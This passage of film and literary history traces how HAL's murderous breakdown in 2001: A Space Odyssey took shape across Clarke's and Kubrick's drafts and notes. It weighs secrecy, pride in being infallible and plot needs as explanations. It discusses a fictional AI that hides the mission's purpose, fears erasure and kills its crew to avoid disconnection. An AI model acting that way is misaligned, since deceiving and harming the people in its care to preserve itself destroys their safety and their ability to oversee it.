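The secrecy and fallibility explanations overlap more than Clarke's and Kubrick's statements suggest. In the novel, Bowman asks HAL whether it might have made a mistake, and HAL replies, "I am incapable of making an error." When the antenna then fails, HAL asks whether the men's confidence in it is fully restored. Clarke's HAL is therefore just as unable to admit a mistake as Kubrick's. On this reading, Clarke added an earlier cause to the breakdown Kubrick described. The order to conceal produces HAL's errors, and because HAL cannot acknowledge them, the astronauts and controllers have to consider disconnecting it.

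Clarke's and Kubrick's explanations still differ on whether HAL would have broken down without a secret to keep. In Clarke's version, the planners caused the disaster, and they can prevent another by not ordering a computer to lie. If Kubrick was right, avoiding such orders would not be enough, because any machine as intelligent as HAL might find evidence that it had made a mistake and react as a troubled person would.

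The plot explanation can be true alongside either of the others, because it concerns the writers' reasons, not HAL's. Kubrick may have wanted a murderous computer for suspense, and Clarke may then have worked out carefully why it would kill. A motive Clarke invented late would still be HAL's motive in the novel, but it would be much weaker evidence that Clarke wrote the story because he feared what secrecy might do to a computer.

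## What the drafts and the dated record show

In the discarded chapters, the whole world knows why Discovery is going to Jupiter. The astronauts give many interviews before they leave, and Whitehead has negotiated the serial, book, film and television rights to the voyage. Athena therefore has no reason to hide the mission's purpose, and it never breaks down.

### Did secrecy and the breakdown arrive together?

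In "The Birth of HAL", his introduction to the chapters set on Earth, Clarke writes that he and Kubrick decided not to keep the mission's purpose secret in the first version. He very much doubts that anyone could have kept it secret for as long as the film assumes. In the film, it has already been secret for eighteen months when the audience first meets HAL.

This pattern fits the secrecy explanation. Athena has nothing to conceal and runs the ship reliably, whereas HAL, which has orders to conceal something, kills the crew. But this compares only two computers, and they differ in other ways. HAL is far more intelligent than Athena and at least appears to have feelings. Kubrick's explanation fits equally well, since Athena shows no pride that a mistake could wound.

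Clarke and Kubrick had other uses for a secret. In the film, officials spread a false story about an epidemic to keep people away from the discovery on the Moon, long before HAL appears. The recording that plays after Bowman disconnects HAL reveals the secret to the audience at a dramatic moment. The writers could have made the mission secret for either purpose and realised only later how the secret might affect a computer.

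Clarke doubted that anyone could keep the secret, which suggests that he did not adopt it for realism. It must have served the story, but he does not say how. He also does not connect the public mission with Athena's good behaviour, although a chapter called "The Birth of HAL" would have been an obvious place to do so.

In the early drafts, human characters keep the secrets. Dr Poole, for example, has private orders to watch his colleagues. In the finished film HAL seems to have taken over this job. When it questions Bowman about the mission, he guesses that it is working on its crew psychology report, and HAL agrees. In the drafts, Poole shows no distress at deceiving his friends. If the secrecy explanation is right, HAL breaks down under a similar burden because its makers built it to report information accurately, whereas Poole, as a doctor, is used to keeping things from people.

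The best evidence that deceit and murder were linked from an early stage is a set of typed notes from 21 October 1965, which Kubrick corrected by hand and which are now in the Stanley Kubrick Archive in London. University of the Arts London's *The Computer*, the catalogue entry for the notes, gives the section headings but not the text. The first three headings are "Its Humanity", "The Lie" and "Paradoxes and Lies". Later headings include "Fear of Erasure", "Plan to Switch to Earth Computer Control" and "Murder".

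"The Lie" could mean the concealment of the mission's purpose or a false report about the ship's equipment. "Paradoxes and Lies" sounds closer to Clarke's account of a computer with contradictory duties than to Kubrick's account of one that cannot bear to be wrong. None of the headings mentions error or pride, although "Hypochondria" may refer to a computer that reports faults it does not have. The notes are eleven weeks older than the first entry in Clarke's printed log about the computer going wrong. They show that Kubrick was considering the computer's lies and its murders at the same time, but they do not prove that secrecy caused the breakdown in this version.

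### Did the killings come before the motive?

Clarke's description of the writing gives the plot explanation some support, because he and Kubrick might well have welcomed a villain while they were struggling with the middle of the story. They had the beginning and, roughly, the end, but the middle "refused to stay in one place". Clarke compares the work to wrestling with a snake anchored at both ends.

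In October 1964, after throwing out their more far-fetched ideas, Clarke and Kubrick settled for "a Galactic Peace Corps and no blood and thunder". By the following spring some of the crew were dying in the story, but the computer was not killing them. On 8 March 1965 Clarke was fighting to stop Kubrick from bringing Dr Poole back from the dead, so Poole had presumably already died in the draft. On 3 May Clarke finished the first draft of the runaway antenna sequence. In the surviving chapters, a jammed throttle causes the runaway.

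In a screenplay dated 6 July 1965, the computer is still named Athena. The University of the Arts London's catalogue describes most of the screenplay as reading like a treatment, a prose outline of events with no specific dialogue. Bowman meets extraterrestrial creatures near the end. The catalogue entry does not mention a rebellious computer, but it is only a few lines long, so the omission is weak evidence that the screenplay lacked one.

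The first hint of a change comes six weeks later. *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) quotes a letter of 20 August from the film's technical adviser, Frederick Ordway, to Roger Caras, who handled promotion for Kubrick's company. Kubrick wanted IBM to design a computer room with devices "that can be used in action sequences", and Ordway had technical questions for IBM because of "some major plot changes in the story". He does not describe the changes, but they evidently affected the computer, and action in a computer room suggests that the computer would do more than calculate orbits.

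BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’* includes the text of Kubrick's memo to Caras of 22 September. The word "mad" describes the expert, not the computer. Kubrick wanted someone who thought about the future of computers and was not a "stick-in-the-mud" to advise on dialogue and jargon, and he asked whether IBM could lend him a person in England. The memo shows that the computer scenes now needed convincing dialogue, which the July screenplay had mostly lacked, but it does not show that the computer had become dangerous.

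According to Abrams, Kubrick told Caras on 4 October that he accepted the criticism of the name Athena and planned to change it. The catalogue describes the computer in the notes of 21 October as "later to be called HAL", so Kubrick had probably dropped the old name before he settled on the new one.

On 15 October Clarke wrote in his log that Kubrick had decided to kill everyone aboard except Bowman. He found this drastic but right, because "Odysseus was the sole survivor", a reason that comes from Homer and has nothing to do with computers or secrecy. The entry is the strongest single piece of evidence for the plot explanation, since it shows Kubrick choosing the deaths and Clarke defending them on story grounds. Accidents had already killed two of the six astronauts in the earlier chapters, and a string of further accidents would have been hard to believe, whereas one killer could account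 for all the deaths.

The entry does not record how the men were to die. Kubrick may already have had the computer in mind, perhaps since the plot changes of August. The decision was not entirely settled, either. Two days later he and Clarke were laughing helplessly over a version in which nobody was in hibernation because all the trainees had lost their nerve. On 19 October Clarke recorded that they had solved their main plot problems "(again!)". The notes on the computer followed two days later.

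Kubrick may have decided on the deaths first and looked for a reason afterwards, but if so, by the dates of these entries, he had begun to find one within six days. The notes already contain the lies, the fear of erasure and a plan to transfer control to a computer on Earth. Together these come close to HAL's motive in the published novel, the fear of disconnection. Clarke therefore probably did not invent the whole motive later to excuse murders that Kubrick had already put in the script.

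Kubrick continued to work on the computer that autumn. The University of the Arts London's catalogue lists a folder of his handwritten plot notes, some dated between 30 October and 19 November, which also contains a typed piece called "Minsky Computer Notes". The title presumably refers to Marvin Minsky, one of the film's scientific advisers. The catalogue gives no date for the typed piece, so we cannot tell from it whether Minsky's ideas inspired the breakdown or helped Kubrick make it plausible.

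Clarke reached the computer's breakdown in the novel on 8 January 1966, when he wrote three thousand words in a day. He was alone in the house with an electric typewriter, and he got quite scared "when the computer started going nuts". His entry for that day can help date the prose, but Kubrick had been making notes on the same events since October, so the breakdown already existed in outline.

### Who supplied the explanation?

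Judging by the surviving papers, Kubrick seems to have been responsible for more of the computer's story than his silence in the film implies. According to the log, he decided to kill off the crew. The notes of 21 October have his corrections on them, though the catalogue does not name the typist. Abrams considers the screenplay of late 1965 and early 1966 mostly Kubrick's work. He also cites the historians James Chapman and Nicholas Cull, who conclude from the correspondence that Kubrick was driving the changes by then and Clarke was losing influence. This supports the blogger mmcirvin's suspicion that Clarke would not have written the conflict this way without Kubrick.

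One screenplay, with pages dated between 4 October 1965 and 25 February 1966, includes a second computer whose purpose is to explain the first, so the record does not show that the conflict was Kubrick's and the explanation Clarke's. The University of the Arts London reports that this "Other HAL" speaks to Bowman in the computer's brain room and tells him what has gone wrong. In the few lines of the scene printed in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, HAL protests that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission. The second computer advises Bowman to ignore this, because HAL has become "dangerously unreliable", and introduces itself as HAL's friend.

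The printed lines don't give the cause of the trouble, so we can't tell from them whether it was secrecy or fallibility. But they show that Kubrick considered explaining HAL's behaviour aloud in the scene where the finished film has only HAL's pleading and Bowman's breathing. A sane second HAL would also have made it harder to believe that any computer this intelligent was bound to break down, and the audience would have wanted to know why only one had.

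Abrams quotes Kubrick as writing in the same screenplay that "mentally and emotionally he is a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure", referring to HAL. So at least two years before the film opened, Kubrick already held the view of HAL's emotions that he later gave to Gelmis. But a computer with emotions could suffer from guilt as well as from wounded pride. Abrams reports that drafts of the screenplay and novel call the computer neurotic and hypochondriac and give it feelings of anger and guilt. He cites screenplays and notes written between October 1965 and February 1966 but does not separate them, so it is unclear which version introduced the guilt that Clarke describes in the novel.

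On 15 March 1966 Kubrick cabled Clarke in Ceylon to ask for "three minutes of poetic Clarkian narration" about HAL's breakdown. Clarke sent it that afternoon, but Kubrick never used it. Kubrick was probably looking for a way to convey a motive he already had, rather than asking Clarke to supply one. The ideas of HAL's lies and fear of erasure were already five months old, and Kubrick had recently tried having a second computer give the explanation. Clarke could write it so quickly because he had finished the corresponding part of the novel in January. He does not print the narration, so readers cannot compare it with the novel's account of HAL's conflicting orders.

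Kubrick was still referring to "a psychotic computer" as one of the story's main themes in August 1966, when he asked Caras whether IBM knew about it. The BFI quotes his worry that the company might feel swindled. Caras replied on 13 September, in a letter quoted by Abrams, that he had long ago explained to IBM "the change in the script" affecting HAL. He had now telephoned its head of public relations again to make clear that HAL causes human deaths. IBM did not object, provided that nobody connected its name with the equipment's failure.

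Caras therefore saw the deadly computer as a departure from the story IBM had first agreed to help with. This confirms that the conflict was a late addition in the sense that it came well over a year after Clarke and Kubrick began work, but it was not late in the making of the film. Kubrick had the main elements on paper two months before shooting started and two and a half years before the film opened.

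The dates on the screenplays are less exact than they look. Michael Benson, who wrote the production history *Space Odyssey*, said in an interview for Science Friday's *50 Years Ago* that there was never a final script and that Kubrick kept changing his mind. The University of the Arts London describes another draft, dated 4 October to 14 December 1965, with pink, blue and green pages, probably because they come from different dates. A scene in such a draft could date from any week in that range. The notes of 21 October are stronger evidence because they have a single date and deal mainly with the computer.

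### Was the danger already in the early scenes?

HAL's crimes closely resemble events that Clarke had already written as tests or accidents. Poole, who is the ship's doctor in the discarded chapters, became the colleague who is awake with Bowman in the finished story.

| In the discarded chapters | In the finished story |
|---|---|
| Socrates refuses an order to switch off two sleepers' oxygen. | HAL switches off three sleepers' life support in the film, and lets the air out of the ship in the novel. |
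| A pod's throttle jams and carries Whitehead away. | HAL uses a pod to kill Poole. |
| The runaway pod knocks off the antenna. | HAL falsely predicts that part of the antenna will fail. |
| Dr Poole dies as Athena revives him. | In the novel, the three sleepers die as Bowman begins to revive them. |
| Bowman fears that Athena may not let him back in. | In the film, HAL refuses to let him back in. |

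One can read the finished story as a deliberate reversal of these scenes. Socrates protects sleeping men despite a person's order to endanger them, whereas HAL kills sleeping men without being told to. HAL never touches its victims, and the film reports their deaths on a screen with the words "Life functions terminated". Abrams quotes the French critic Michel Chion, who points out that "functions" puts a human life on the same level as the working of a machine. Athena had used similar language, tactlessly, in the earlier scene where Dr Poole was dying, announcing that all his systems were "No-Go".

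Forster's team has not reached the Third of Asimov's Laws of Robotics, on self-protection, so Socrates can put the sleepers first without weighing their lives against its own. HAL does have its own existence to protect, and Kubrick's headings from October 1965 include "Fear of Erasure." HAL defends itself by killing the people in its care, which puts the Third Law before the First.

Clarke also knew the murderous robot as a stock figure. On Forster's notice, a cartoon beside the First Law shows a metal monster splitting a man in two with a battleaxe and saying, "Dr Frankenstein, I presume." The visiting congressmen laugh at it. As early as 28 May 1964, Clarke had suggested to Kubrick that the story's aliens might be machines that regard organic life as a hideous disease, and Kubrick liked the idea. Both men could imagine hostile machines from the beginning, but they did not yet put one in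 charge of the ship.

The case for simple reuse is stronger on the details. Only a few things can go wrong in an interesting way on a spaceship in deep space. Life support may fail while the crew sleep, or someone working outside may not get back. The antenna is an obvious target for any writer who wants to cut the ship off from Earth. Clarke often reused abandoned material, and he kept names as well as situations. One of the pods in the published novel is called Betty, as Whitehead's is in the draft. Two of the three sleepers who die in the novel share the names of Whitehead and Kaminski, the two men Socrates guards.

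HAL kills the men whom Socrates refused to harm, but the repeated names are weak evidence that Clarke intended a reversal, because he used them throughout the discarded chapters and gave the characters different fates. Whitehead is lost in a pod, and Kaminski survives the voyage to Jupiter. Clarke never says that he meant the novel's deaths as an answer to the oxygen test, even when he introduces Socrates and HAL as versions of the same character.

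Kubrick's notes suggest a more gradual process than a planned reversal, because he apparently had both an accident and a murder in the same outline, at least for a time. "The Accident" still appears among the headings, followed by "Nantucket Sleigh Ride", a whalers' term for a boat towed by a harpooned whale, which would also describe an astronaut dragged along by a runaway pod. "Murder" comes several headings later. Near the end Bowman puts up an antenna, a task left over from the version in which a collision had torn it off.

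Reuse therefore explains the pod, the antenna and the sleepers better than a deliberate plan to invert "Man and Robot", which Clarke had probably written sixteen months earlier. But the early scenes already contained a danger, because the sleepers could do nothing for themselves and Bowman could not open an airlock without the computer's help. In those chapters the danger is a fault in a machine. To make the computer a killer, Kubrick and Clarke only had to give it a reason to use the power it already had over the crew.
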